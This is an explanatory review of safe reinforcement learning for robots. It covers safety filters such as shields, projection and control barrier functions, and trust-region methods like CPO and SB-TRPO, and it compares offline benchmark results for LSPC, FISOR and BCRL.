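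Oh and colleagues tested this design on a simulated wheeled robot, using the simulator itself for the predictions. The robot had no violations in five training runs on either of two tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of two methods without a filter. A version that used a learned critic instead of predictions still had some violations, though fewer than those two methods. Avoiding every violation therefore depended on a perfect model, which isn't available for a real machine.

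### Projection to the nearest safe action

A shield discards the whole proposal even if only part of it is dangerous. Projection changes the proposal as little as possible:

$$\Phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{a'}\ \|a' - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

Here a is the proposed action and 𝒜_safe(s) is the set of safe actions in state s. Suppose a robot near a wall may approach it at no more than 1 m/s, and the policy proposes moving at 3 m/s towards the wall and 4 m/s along it. Projection reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 m/s and leaves the speed along it at 4 m/s. A shield whose backup is to stop would also have ended the robot's motion along the wall.

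The nearest safe action is guaranteed to be unique only if the safe set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two safe actions is also safe. The safe set in the earlier example, where an obstacle can be passed on the left or the right, is not convex. Engineers usually use a smaller convex set inside the true safe set, which rules out some safe actions.

### Control barrier functions

Projection needs a definition of the safe set, and a control barrier function supplies one. It gives each state a safety margin m(s), which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. An action is permitted if the margin shrinks by at most a fraction α in one step:

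$$m(s_{t+1}) \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\, m(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

If the margin is 10 m, it must still be at least 9 m after the step when α = 0.1, or at least 5 m when α = 0.5. After k steps, the margin is at least (1 − α)^k times its starting value, so it can approach zero but never become negative.

For the car, a suitable margin is its distance from the obstacle minus its stopping distance. At a constant 20 m/s, the margin shrinks by 2 m per step. The car may keep this speed only while 2 m is at most a fraction α of the margin, so α determines where it must start slowing down.

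| α | Least margin one step after 10 m | Least margin ten steps after 10 m | Distance at which the car must start to slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 m | 3.5 m | 60 m |
| 0.5 | 5 m | 1 cm | 44 m |
| 1 | 0 m | 0 m | 42 m |

At α = 1, the car starts to slow at the same point as with the shield. With smaller values, it slows earlier and more gently.

The choice of margin matters as much as α. If the engineer used the plain distance to the obstacle, α = 0.1 would let the car keep its full speed until it was 20 m away, even though it needs 40 m to stop. A poor margin can also be too strict, as it was for the drone that flew only horizontally in Yu and colleagues' test.

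The meaning of α also depends on how often the filter acts. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) shows that for short steps, α is approximately a fixed rate per second multiplied by the step length. A filter that acts 100 times a second therefore needs an α of about 0.01 to be as cautious as one that acts 10 times a second with α = 0.1.

A small α delays violations but can make them larger, because it requires less correction once the machine is over the boundary. The error term in Yang and colleagues' proof implies that if each step can leave the margin lower than predicted by an amount e, the worst possible margin in the long run is −e/α. With errors of 5 cm, the worst violation is 50 cm for α = 0.1 and 5 cm for α = 1.

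### A tolerated failure probability

In other filters, the setting is a probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) presents a recovery shield for machines with unknown dynamics. The engineer supplies a simple backup controller and a set of states in which that controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The program learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. The uncertainty is small near recorded data and large elsewhere.

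Before each action, the shield predicts one step under the policy and then a series of steps under the backup. It computes an ellipsoid around each predicted state to represent the uncertainty. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one also lies inside the backup's own set.

The failure probability tolerated at each step controls how cautious the policy is by determining the size of the ellipsoids. Lowering it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 increases their radius from 2.3 to 3.7 standard deviations. Where the model is certain, this extra caution restricts the policy only slightly. The probabilities add up over an episode, so 1 in 10,000 per step guarantees at least a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation.

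That guarantee holds only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The ellipsoid's radius of 3.7 standard deviations also comes from a bell curve for one variable, but the ellipsoid covers four. With four variables, it misses about 0.8% of the distribution instead of the intended 0.01%, by a calculation that is not in the paper. Many of the missed states would still be safe, but the true tolerance may be looser than the setting suggests.

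Goodall's shield had a measured safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training on all ten simulated tasks. On seven of them, it had or tied for the highest reward among the methods that reached 1.000. Its reward compared with less safe methods varied widely. When the task was to move a cart at a set speed while balancing a pole, the shielded policy got a reward of 31, while Constrained Policy Optimization got 152 with a safety probability of 0.98. On one obstacle course, the shielded policy got 23, while Constrained Policy Optimization got 15 with a safety probability of 0.94.

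The shield allowed violations early in training, before the model had enough data. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, it also overrode the policy at every step. The robot earned exactly the 1,000 points available for staying upright, so its perfect safety record is due to the backup controller and can't be used to judge the learned policy.

### A margin based on recent errors

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) deals with machines whose friction, mass or other physical properties change between episodes. Its predictor uses a weighted combination of a fixed set of learned functions and updates the weights from the machine's latest movements, without retraining.

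The shield sets its margin by conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to bound the next one. The designer chooses a failure probability δ, which was 2% in the experiments. Given 99 past errors, the basic version then sets the bound Γ to the 98th smallest of them. If the errors keep the same pattern, the next one exceeds Γ at most 2% of the time. The adaptive version keeps adjusting the bound as conditions change.

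If the machine is far from any hazard, the shield lets the policy act. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each and calculates

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted margin} - 2L\,\Gamma$$

where L is the most the margin can change per unit of prediction error. The factor of 2 allows for errors about both the machine and its surroundings. With L = 1 and a predicted margin of 0.3 m, the action passes if Γ is 0.1 m but fails if a slippery floor has pushed Γ up to 0.2 m. The shield chooses at random among the best actions that pass. If none pass, it takes the one with the highest score.

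Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most δ + ε̄(1 − δ), where ε̄ reflects how often the shield has no safe action available. Even if ε̄ is zero, this bound permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 when δ = 2%, which is twice the strict benchmark limit that Zheng and colleagues use. And ε̄ may not be zero, because the shield usually checks only one or two steps ahead and can allow a move out of the feasible region.

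The experiments covered four tasks with each of two simulated robots. Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training penalty for actions with high predicted costs. In tests with more obstacles and with physical properties outside the training range, the combination consistently had one of the best balances of reward and safety, even though the competing methods received the true physical properties as inputs. The full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and the method took 5% to 45% longer per episode than the same algorithm without it.

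### The need for a model

The most common objection is that a filter has to predict the consequences of an action before anyone has tried it. Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* that barrier functions and predictive shields need detailed knowledge of the machine, which is often missing early in learning.

Both shields with learned models address this objection, but Goodall's still needs a working backup controller in advance, and the one by Kwon and colleagues needs 1,000 recorded episodes from an already trained policy.

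Dawood and colleagues do without the model. A second network multiplies each component of the action by a number between 0 and 1, which is lower when a cost critic predicts danger. This does not guarantee safety. It suits machines for which smaller actions are safer, such as a robot arm with overheating motors, but it could not make a car brake harder than its policy proposes.

### When no action passes

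There may also be no action that satisfies all of a filter's conditions. For example, when a car has an obstacle ahead and a truck close behind, one barrier condition may require braking while another forbids it. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, such failures remain a core problem for barrier filters, especially near the boundary of the safe set.

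A recovery shield largely avoids the problem, because its last approval included a plan for the backup. Barrier filters often add **slack** instead, which lets an action break the condition by an amount σ at a price. The filter then minimizes the change to the action plus a penalty:

$$\|a'-a\|^2 + p\,\sigma^2$$

The weight p controls how cautious the filter is, but its effect depends on the policy. In the earlier example, the robot may approach a wall at no more than 1 m/s. If the policy proposes 3 m/s, the filter outputs 1 + 2/(1 + p), which is 1.2 m/s for p = 9. If the policy proposes 11 m/s, the same filter allows 2 m/s. The filter therefore permits a larger violation when the policy proposes a higher speed, even though a safe action was available both times. Penalizing σ instead of σ² prevents these violations if the weight is high enough. The review also warns that slack can hide errors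 in the model.

Even when safe actions exist, the machine can get stuck. If the goal lies directly behind an obstacle, the policy keeps outputting forward motion and projection keeps cancelling it. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) shows that barrier filters can make a stable controller stall, circle endlessly or drift away without limit. For linear systems, the paper proposes tuning the controller and the filter together, which removed some of the stalling points in simulated obstacle courses. However, tuning them together gives up some of the separation between reward and safety that made filters attractive.

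### What the policy learns behind a filter

A filter can also remove feedback the policy needs to correct its mistakes. If the robot may approach the wall at no more than 1 m/s, the filter changes proposals of 2, 3 and 10 m/s to 1 m/s, so they all earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this action aliasing. If the best speed is 0.5 m/s, a policy that proposes 10 m/s gets no signal to propose less.

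Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways to train with projection. The first treats the filter as part of the environment. The critic evaluates the policy's original proposals, so it should give 2, 3 and 10 m/s the same value, which leaves the policy with no gradient to follow. The second treats the filter as part of the policy, as a final layer that training can differentiate through. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, but raising or lowering the proposal doesn't change the filter's output, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

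They prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is part of the policy or part of the environment. For algorithms with a random policy and a critic that rates only states, every training update is identical too. The choice matters for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. When the filter is part of the policy, the training signal is always zero in the blocked direction. When it is part of the environment, the signal vanishes only if the critic is perfect, and a real critic's errors can leave enough signal for learning to continue.

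The experiments fit this explanation. With a deterministic algorithm, the two approaches performed about equally on a pendulum task. Treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better for balancing a drone, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. Several training runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge.

The usual remedy is to penalize each correction in proportion to the squared distance between the proposed and the safe action. With penalties adapted to each approach, the better of two versions with the filter inside the policy matched or beat the environment approach on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as long to train. The penalty weight also has to be tuned, and on the pendulum, large weights made the environment approach much worse.

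A penalty also helps if the filter might fail or run too slowly on the machine. Yang and colleagues trained policies to reach a goal among obstacles and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. A policy trained behind a barrier filter succeeded 98.8% of the time with the filter but only 38.7% without it. A policy trained with neither filter nor penalty did better than that, at 51.4%. Adding a penalty to training with the filter raised success without the filter to 92.7%. Training with the penalty alone achieved 91.9%, so nearly all of the safety that the policy itself learned came from the penalty. The filter mainly prevented violations during training.

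Oh and colleagues' theorem partly answers the objection that filters distort learning. They prove that a policy with a perfect filter can reach the best safe reward without any penalty, as long as the training algorithm converges to the optimum. Markgraf and colleagues' failed runs show that a deterministic algorithm may not reach the optimum when the filter is part of the policy. Oh and colleagues avoided that failure by keeping the filter in the environment and using a random policy.

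## Whether strictness itself costs reward

In theory, a perfect safety filter doesn't reduce the reward a safe policy can earn. But policies trained under strict constraints often earn little, and researchers disagree about why. Koirala and colleagues blame the hard constraint for FISOR's low reward. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* also treats some conservatism as a consequence of hard safety. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, instead blame the training, arguing that most existing algorithms were designed for soft constraints and break down when the limit is zero. Hazra and colleagues also blame the training, which they say often becomes unstable close to a limit.

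Only a looser constraint can recover reward lost because of the constraint itself, but a better algorithm could recover reward lost because of poor training without allowing more violations.

### Three sources of lost reward

A policy that never breaks a rule also meets every looser limit. Loosening the limit therefore only adds policies to choose from, so the best policy under a limit of zero can't earn more reward than the best policy under a limit of 10. It may earn just as much if the most rewarding behaviour is safe.

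Write R*(d) for the highest expected reward return under a cost limit d, and R*_region for the highest that a policy can earn inside the region a method has learned. If the trained policy earns R_π, its shortfall against the looser limit is

$$R^*(d)-R_\pi=\underbrace{R^*(d)-R^*(0)}_{\text{price of the limit}}+\underbrace{R^*(0)-R^*_{\text{region}}}_{\text{region error}}+\underbrace{R^*_{\text{region}}-R_\pi}_{\text{optimization error}}$$

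Suppose a delivery robot could earn a reward of 100 by cutting across a forbidden lawn and 90 by the best legal route. Its learned safety region also excludes the path beside the lawn, so the best remaining route is worth 75, and imperfect training reduces the robot's actual reward to 60. Of the 40 lost, the limit itself accounts for 10, the region error for 15, and the optimization error for 15. The region error can also be negative, as when the learned region wrongly includes a corner of the lawn and the robot earns extra reward by breaking the rule.

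Benchmarks usually report only R_π, so they can't show how much of the lost reward is due to the limit and how much to the policy's errors. Comparing two trained policies doesn't isolate the reward lost to the limit either, because the policy with the looser limit also has errors. If the robot trained to allow shortcuts earned only 80, the measured gap would be 20, twice the reward actually lost to the limit.

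If another policy earns more reward while being at least as safe, strictness can't explain why the lower-scoring policy earned less, because the extra reward was available at that level of safety. In Koirala and colleagues' results on an easy driving task with sparse traffic, LSPC-S had a normalized reward of 0.62 and FISOR 0.38, although LSPC-S ignores reward and had the lower cost. Something other than strictness must explain that gap. Strictness also can't explain the reward FISOR lost when Zheng and colleagues gave it a cost critic, since its goal of zero violations didn't change.

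### Constrained Policy Optimization

The clearest test of the rival explanations concerns an algorithm from 2017 that learns through live trials. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted a policy that nearly satisfies its cost limit throughout training, as well as at the end. Their algorithm, CPO, improves the policy in small steps. Writing R(π) and C(π) for a policy's expected reward and cost returns, and π_k for the policy after k steps, each step looks for

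$$\max_{\pi}\ R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta$$

The second condition keeps the new policy close to the current one. It limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to an average of δ over the states the current policy visits. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region.

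CPO needs this trust region because it estimates the reward and cost of a slightly different policy using only data from the current one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that these estimates match the true values and their gradients at the current policy but become less reliable further away. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update with a stricter guarantee, which penalizes any change to the policy. When the discount factor is near 1, the penalty is so steep that the policy would hardly change. The trust region allows larger steps, but its guarantees on the cost are only approximate.

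When no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as far as the region allows. A policy that learns to stay under a limit of 25 needs recovery only occasionally, but with a limit of zero, recovery can last for most of training because a policy with any randomness usually has a small chance of violating the limit.

### How a policy gets stuck

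Wagner and colleagues show with a small example that recovery steps can trap a policy at a low reward. A robot stands outside a room and earns a reward for going in. Inside, one action is harmless and another breaks a rule. The best policy always goes in and takes the harmless action, earning the full reward without breaking the rule.

At first the robot goes in with probability p and takes the unsafe action there with probability q, so its chance of a violation is pq. It can lower that chance by taking the unsafe action less often or by going in less often. A recovery step ignores reward, so it does some of both. The trust region keeps q above zero, so going in always carries some risk, and CPO never raises p again. Wagner and colleagues prove that the policy's reward can't exceed the initial p times the maximum reward.

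It can end up lower still. If the steps are small and there is no discounting, a short calculation that is not in the paper shows that recovery multiplies the odds of going in by 1 − q, with q at its starting value. The worse the robot behaves in the room at first, the less often it ends up going in. With p = q = 0.5 at the start, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2, so the robot ends up going in a third of the time. With the same p but q = 0.9, it ends up going in only 9% of the time.

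The limit does not lower the achievable reward in this example, because the policy with the highest reward is perfectly safe. No learned safety region excludes the room either, so all of the lost reward is due to optimization error.

### SB-TRPO: a strict goal with gentler steps

SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimization) keeps the goal of zero violations but asks less of each step. Let c_k* be the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region. The new policy has to satisfy

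$$C(\pi)\ \le\ C(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(C(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big),\qquad 0<\beta\le 1$$

and among the policies in the trust region that do, SB-TRPO takes the one with the most reward. If the current cost is 20 and the lowest cost within reach is 16, then β = 0.75 requires a cost of at most 17. Setting β = 1 requires 16, which leaves no choice except between policies that tie for the lowest cost. This is CPO's recovery step, and when a policy with zero cost is within reach, β = 1 also reproduces CPO's ordinary step.

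With β below 1, the robot outside the room can escape the trap. An update may sharply lower the chance of the unsafe action and slightly raise the chance of going in, as long as the product of the two chances falls far enough. Wagner and colleagues prove that in any problem with finitely many states and actions, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value for every β. For every β below 1, the reward also converges to the best possible at that cost.

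The proof separates the strictness of the limit from the strictness of each update. The limit is zero for every β, so β changes only how hard each update pushes towards it. Requiring the largest possible reduction in every update can lower the reward below what the limit allows.

The proof assumes exact updates, which a neural network can't provide. In practice, the program computes two small changes to the network, one that raises reward fastest and one that lowers cost fastest, and mixes them using just enough of the cost-lowering change to meet the requirement. Suppose the cost-lowering change would cut the cost by 4 and the reward-raising change would raise it by 2. With β = 0.75, the mix has to cut the cost by 3, so five sixths of it must be the cost-lowering change. With β = 1, the reward-raising change gets no weight.

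### Tests at a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on Safety Gymnasium. They set the cost limit of the other algorithms to zero and used β = 0.75 for SB-TRPO on every task. They trained each algorithm for 20 million steps, with five runs per task.

They used two measures suited to a hard constraint. Safety probability is the share of episodes with no violation. Safe reward is the average reward per episode, counting any episode with a violation as zero. In Car Circle, a wheeled robot earns the most reward by driving fast around the outer edge of a circle, but it must stay within the permitted area. In Point Goal, a simpler robot has to reach a goal among hazards and vases. In Hopper Velocity, a one-legged robot moves forward under a speed limit. Each cell gives safe reward, then safety probability.

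| Algorithm | Car Circle | Point Goal | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO, β = 0.75 | 7.5 / 0.99 | 1.6 / 0.68 | 860 / 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.96 / 0.99 | −1.3 / 0.86 | 880 / 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 / 0.81 | 0.09 / 0.79 | 72 / 0.60 |

Car Circle provides the strongest evidence that training, rather than strictness, lowers reward. SB-TRPO and CPO had the same safety probability, but SB-TRPO's safe reward was nearly eight times as high, so more reward was available at that level of safety than CPO found. In videos, CPO's robot moved back and forth near the centre of the circle, where it seldom broke a rule and earned little reward.

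The directions of the updates fit this explanation. An update at 90° to the direction of increasing reward leaves reward roughly unchanged, and one at a wider angle lowers it. On Car Circle, most of CPO's updates were at about 90° or more, as expected if CPO spent much of its training in recovery. Most of SB-TRPO's updates were between 60° and 70°.

Demanding the largest cost reduction at every step doesn't always trap a policy. On Hopper Velocity, CPO had no violations and did as well as SB-TRPO.

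SB-TRPO also differed from CPO in ways other than β. The version in the table uses no critic, while CPO uses two, and some numerical settings for calculating each update differed. Wagner and colleagues tried β from 0.6 to 0.9 but report no run of their own program at β = 1, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from β alone.

SB-TRPO's reward on Car Circle also doesn't show how much reward a safe policy could get. Dividing safe reward by safety probability gives the average reward in episodes without a violation, which is about 7.6 for SB-TRPO and about 14 for TRPO-Lagrangian, a standard method with a Lagrange multiplier. TRPO-Lagrangian's policies had violations in nearly a fifth of episodes, so some of their safe episodes may have been lucky. Still, SB-TRPO may be missing a good deal of safe reward.

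The results on the harder tasks are weaker evidence of how much the limit reduces reward. On the four tasks that involve pushing a box or reaching a goal, SB-TRPO completed only 66% to 79% of episodes without a violation. On Point Goal, it earned more reward than CPO, but its average cost was 18, about twice CPO's, so the extra reward may not have been available at CPO's level of safety.

Even so, strictness can't fully explain CPO's negative reward on Point Goal. The task rewards progress towards the goal, so a robot that never moved would get about zero reward, which is more than CPO got, and would be unlikely to hit anything.

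Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining danger to the cost signal, which gives no warning of near misses on the goal and pushing tasks. They recommend adding a safeguard when the policy is in use. The review similarly recommends training with soft penalties and then adding a hard filter to the finished policy.

### β as a setting

When Wagner and colleagues raised β from 0.6 to 0.9, the policies' reward fell almost linearly as their safety improved. This tradeoff may partly reflect when training stopped, because their theorem implies that every β below 1 eventually reaches the same cost and the same reward, at least in finite problems with exact updates. When they trained SB-TRPO for more than twice as long on a button-pressing task, both reward and safety were still improving.

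The effect of a given β also depends on the rest of the algorithm. On Point Goal at β = 0.75, a version of SB-TRPO with critics had a safe reward of 5.0 and a safety probability of 0.51. Raising β to 0.8 cut the safe reward by two thirds, to 1.7, and raised the safety probability to 0.69. These results are close to those of the version without critics at β = 0.75. Wagner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method isn't overly sensitive to β.

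### Raising the limit instead

If strictness lowers reward, raising the limit should increase it. Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15 for four of the other algorithms on four tasks. They conclude that safety fell without a matching gain in reward. That holds for some of the algorithms, but not for CPO on Car Circle, where safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 while safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.54. For C-TRPO, a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies, safe reward rose from 0.54 to 11 and safety probability fell from 0.97 to 0.69.

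Raising the limit allows behaviour that was previously forbidden, but it also reduces optimization error by getting CPO out of recovery, so these gains don't show how much reward was lost to the zero limit itself. SB-TRPO helps to separate the two effects. It had a safe reward of 7.5 with almost no violations, so CPO could have made most of its gain in safe reward without a looser limit.

Safe reward favours strict methods, though. On Swimmer Velocity, where a swimming robot has to keep to a speed limit, CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.001 when the limit on violations rose to 15. Nearly every episode then contained a violation, so its safe reward was almost zero however well it swam. Safe reward is a sensible measure if one violation is a disaster, but it can't show what a designer gains by deliberately permitting a few.

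Wagner and colleagues point out that a designer might set a positive limit because the algorithm can't learn with a lower one, even if no violation is acceptable. They estimate that learning requires allowing a cost of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and about 10 when the simpler robot pushes a box, but well below 1 on the circle and speed tasks. A limit set to make learning possible compensates for a weakness in training, but it still applies to the finished policy.

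### A grid world with a known optimum

Measuring directly how much reward the limit takes away requires knowing the true optimum, which is unknown for the robot tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore tested their method, BCRL, on a problem small enough to solve exactly. An agent moves across a grid towards a target and loses one point per step. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability p, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. Lower values of p make the agent more likely to end up somewhere unsafe by accident.

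They compared three policies under two cost limits. One ignores cost altogether, one is the true optimum under the limit, found by linear programming, and one follows BCRL's rule for permitted actions. The differences between them separate the losses:

- **Price of the limit:** the reward of the policy that ignores cost, minus that of the true optimum under the limit.
- **Region error:** the reward of the true optimum, minus that of BCRL.

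There is almost no optimization error, because Brahmanage and Kumar gave the program the grid's true probabilities and solved for BCRL's best policy exactly. Their only approximation was rounding the remaining budget to one of a fixed set of values.

BCRL met the limit in every case that had a solution. Its reward matched the optimum when movement was fully reliable and fell slightly short when it was not. This shortfall comes from error in the safety region, because soft budget tracking forbids some actions that would meet the limit when outcomes are random. When movement was too unreliable, no policy could meet the limit, so there was no optimum to compare with.

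The experiment shows that a method can confine a policy to a safe region and lose very little reward beyond the loss caused by the limit itself. It doesn't settle whether a hard constraint greatly reduces reward, because both limits were positive. It also can't show how much reward BCRL loses when it has to learn its region from data. FISOR could be tested similarly on the toy task with two hazards, where Zheng and colleagues had already computed the true feasible region. Comparing the best reward inside that region with the best inside the learned one would measure FISOR's region error directly.

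For the larger benchmark tasks, Brahmanage and Kumar offer indirect evidence. They counted how many of the recorded actions BCRL's critic would permit. It permitted nearly all of them in most tasks when the remaining budget was 15 or more, and 99% in one driving task and one box-pushing task when the budget was 5. They conclude that the region isn't too conservative. But the few excluded actions could be the most rewarding ones, and a critic that underestimates danger would also permit nearly everything.

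They also stopped the cost critic's training early to see how much its quality matters. On CarCircle1, a critic with 20% of the usual training gave a normalized reward of 0.68 and a normalized cost of 2.79. With full training, both were 0.50. The policy got less reward with the better critic, mainly because the poor one had let it break the cost limit. On HopperVelocity, full training raised the reward from 0.47 to 0.61 and lowered the cost from 1.09 to 0.75. The cost limits were the same throughout, so the extra reward on HopperVelocity came entirely from a better estimate of what was safe.

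## What the methods score on the shared benchmark

Most of the published evidence on which method earns the most reward while staying safe comes from the DSRL benchmark, and it conflicts. LSPC, which confines the policy to an adjustable region of actions, stayed well under the cost limits in its own developers' tests, but its average cost exceeded the limit in all three groups of tasks when a rival team tested it.

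### The test protocol

Under the standard protocol, researchers train a method three times on each task, each time with a different random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices). They test each trained version for 20 episodes under each of the three standard cost limits, so each score is an average over 180 episodes.

CAPS, CCAC, BCRL and the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) can act more cautiously when the cost limit is low. LSPC and FISOR don't use the limit to choose actions, so changing it only changes the number their cost is divided by.

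The best method on a task is the one with the highest normalized reward among those whose normalized cost is below 1. Koirala and colleagues also credit a safer method whose reward is within 0.05 of the best. Otherwise, a cost of 0.9 counts the same as zero.

BCRL budgets discounted cost, but the benchmark counts undiscounted cost, so BCRL needs an adjustment. At every test step, the program divides the unused part of the limit evenly among the remaining steps and converts the result to a discounted budget. A limit of 20 over 1,000 steps allows 0.02 per step, or a discounted budget of about 2. If the first 500 steps pass without a violation, the budget rises to about 4. The rule is sensible, but it replaces the soft budget tracking in Brahmanage and Kumar's theorem, so the theorem doesn't cover the policies scored on the benchmark.

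### The scores

Each cell in the table gives normalized reward, then normalized cost. The BCRL paper covers all 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks, and the LSPC paper covers 11 of them. The averages for the best policies and the counts in the last column are calculated from the papers' task scores.

| Method | Scores from | MetaDrive | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
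| LSPC-O | LSPC paper | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.54 / 0.20 | 0 of 28 |
| LSPC-S | LSPC paper | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.04 | 1 of 28 |
| FISOR | LSPC paper | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.03 | 0 of 28 |
| LSPC | BCRL paper, last policy | 0.74 / 1.24 | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 18 of 38 |
| CAPS | BCRL paper, last policy | 0.38 / 0.54 | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 4 of 38 |
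| CCAC | BCRL paper, last policy | −0.06 / 0.07 | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | 16 of 38 |
| CDT | BCRL paper, earlier published results | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 17 of 38 |
| BCRL | BCRL paper, last policy | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0 of 38 |
| LSPC | BCRL paper, best policy | 0.72 / 0.40 | 0.32 / 0.46 | 0.55 / 0.33 | 1 of 38 |
| BCRL | BCRL paper, best policy | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.41 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0 of 38 |

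### LSPC against FISOR

In the LSPC paper, LSPC-O gets a higher reward than FISOR in every group of tasks, and twice the reward on the MetaDrive driving tasks. But FISOR gets a higher reward on 6 of the 28 tasks: CarGoal1 (0.49 against 0.31), CarPush1 (0.28 against 0.18), CarPush2, CarButton2, BallRun and AntRun. FISOR's cost is no higher than LSPC-O's on any of these six, so LSPC-O's extra violations there don't bring it a higher reward than FISOR's.

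Four of those six are navigation tasks, in which a simulated car must reach goals, push boxes or press buttons among hazards. Across all six navigation tasks in the comparison, FISOR averaged 0.16 and LSPC-O averaged 0.10. LSPC-O's lead on Safety Gymnasium comes entirely from the other five tasks, in which robots move under a speed limit. It averaged 0.77 on those, and FISOR averaged 0.46.

One possible explanation is that danger in the navigation tasks depends on where the car is. FISOR estimates which states are dangerous, while LSPC gives the policy the same range of codes in every state. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and both methods do poorly on the navigation tasks, earning very low rewards.

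Zheng and colleagues designed FISOR to avoid violations altogether, but the scoring gives it little credit for this. The formula can't represent that goal because it divides cost by the limit, and FISOR's implied limit is zero. Koirala and colleagues add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. A fairer measure for FISOR is the number of tasks with an average cost of 0.00, which was 9 of the 28 for FISOR, 5 for LSPC-S and 3 for LSPC-O. FISOR therefore did best of the three at avoiding violations altogether, but it still fell short of that on two thirds of the tasks.

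### Why the two papers disagree about LSPC

Brahmanage and Kumar ran LSPC with its developers' code and settings. On the driving tasks, they got an average reward of 0.74, close to the published 0.72, but a cost more than four times the published one.

On Safety Gymnasium, much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Koirala and colleagues left out ten tasks, eight with a simple "point" robot and two in which a car drives in a circle. In the rerun, LSPC's average cost was 0.66 on the 11 tasks they included and 1.59 on the ten they left out. Nearly all of the difference comes from four circle tasks, two for each robot, with costs from 1.86 to 4.18. LSPC's average over the other 17 tasks is 0.66. In the circle tasks, reward is highest near the edge of the permitted area, so a small error in the learned region can lead to a high cost.

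Both papers used the same 17 tasks in the other two groups, so the choice of tasks can't explain the disagreement there. Brahmanage and Kumar point to the training procedure instead. They say Koirala and colleagues trained LSPC for a million steps, tested the policy every 20,000 steps and reported the best of the 50 policies. The rerun followed the benchmark's usual practice of training for 100,000 steps, or 200,000 on the driving tasks, and scoring the last policy.

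Reporting the best of 50 policies makes a method look safer than it is if that policy is chosen and scored on the same test episodes. Suppose all 50 policies have a true cost of 1.0, and each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest result will then be about 0.33 on average, even though that policy is no safer than the others. Brahmanage and Kumar's main objection is that choosing a policy this way requires a simulator.

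They also trained LSPC for a million steps and reported its best policies. The average cost was then well under the limit in all three groups, and only PointButton2 exceeded it, at 1.01. This broadly confirms the published results when the original procedure is used, though the costs were still somewhat higher than Koirala and colleagues reported. The largest difference in reward was on HopperVelocity, where the published reward is 0.69 with no violations and the best policy in the rerun earned 0.24. This task accounts for all the difference in average reward on the 11 shared Safety Gymnasium tasks.

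However, the best-policy test changed both how long LSPC trained and how its policy was chosen. LSPC may have become safer because it trained for longer, which would mean the main comparison stopped it too early. Or it may only have looked safer because the researchers could choose among 50 policies, in which case a designer without a simulator can't expect to match the published scores. Scoring the last policy of each million-step run would separate these explanations, but Brahmanage and Kumar don't report those scores.

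### How fair the rerun is

Both comparisons come from researchers who were also testing their own method and put more work into tuning it. Brahmanage and Kumar chose BCRL's settings by hand with the help of an automated search, and used different settings for each group of tasks. They ran CCAC with its developers' settings, even on tasks for which those developers had published no results. CCAC failed in opposite ways, earning almost no reward on the driving tasks and exceeding the limit threefold on Safety Gymnasium, though better settings might have helped.

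BCRL's results depend heavily on its settings in some tasks. On BallRun, where a ball-shaped robot runs along a track, BCRL's normalized cost was 0.07 with the reward critic's expectile at 0.5. At 0.6, the value BCRL uses for the other two groups of tasks, the cost was 3.30. On DroneRun, the same change raised the cost from 0.54 to 2.75. A designer with only recorded data would have had little reason to prefer 0.5.

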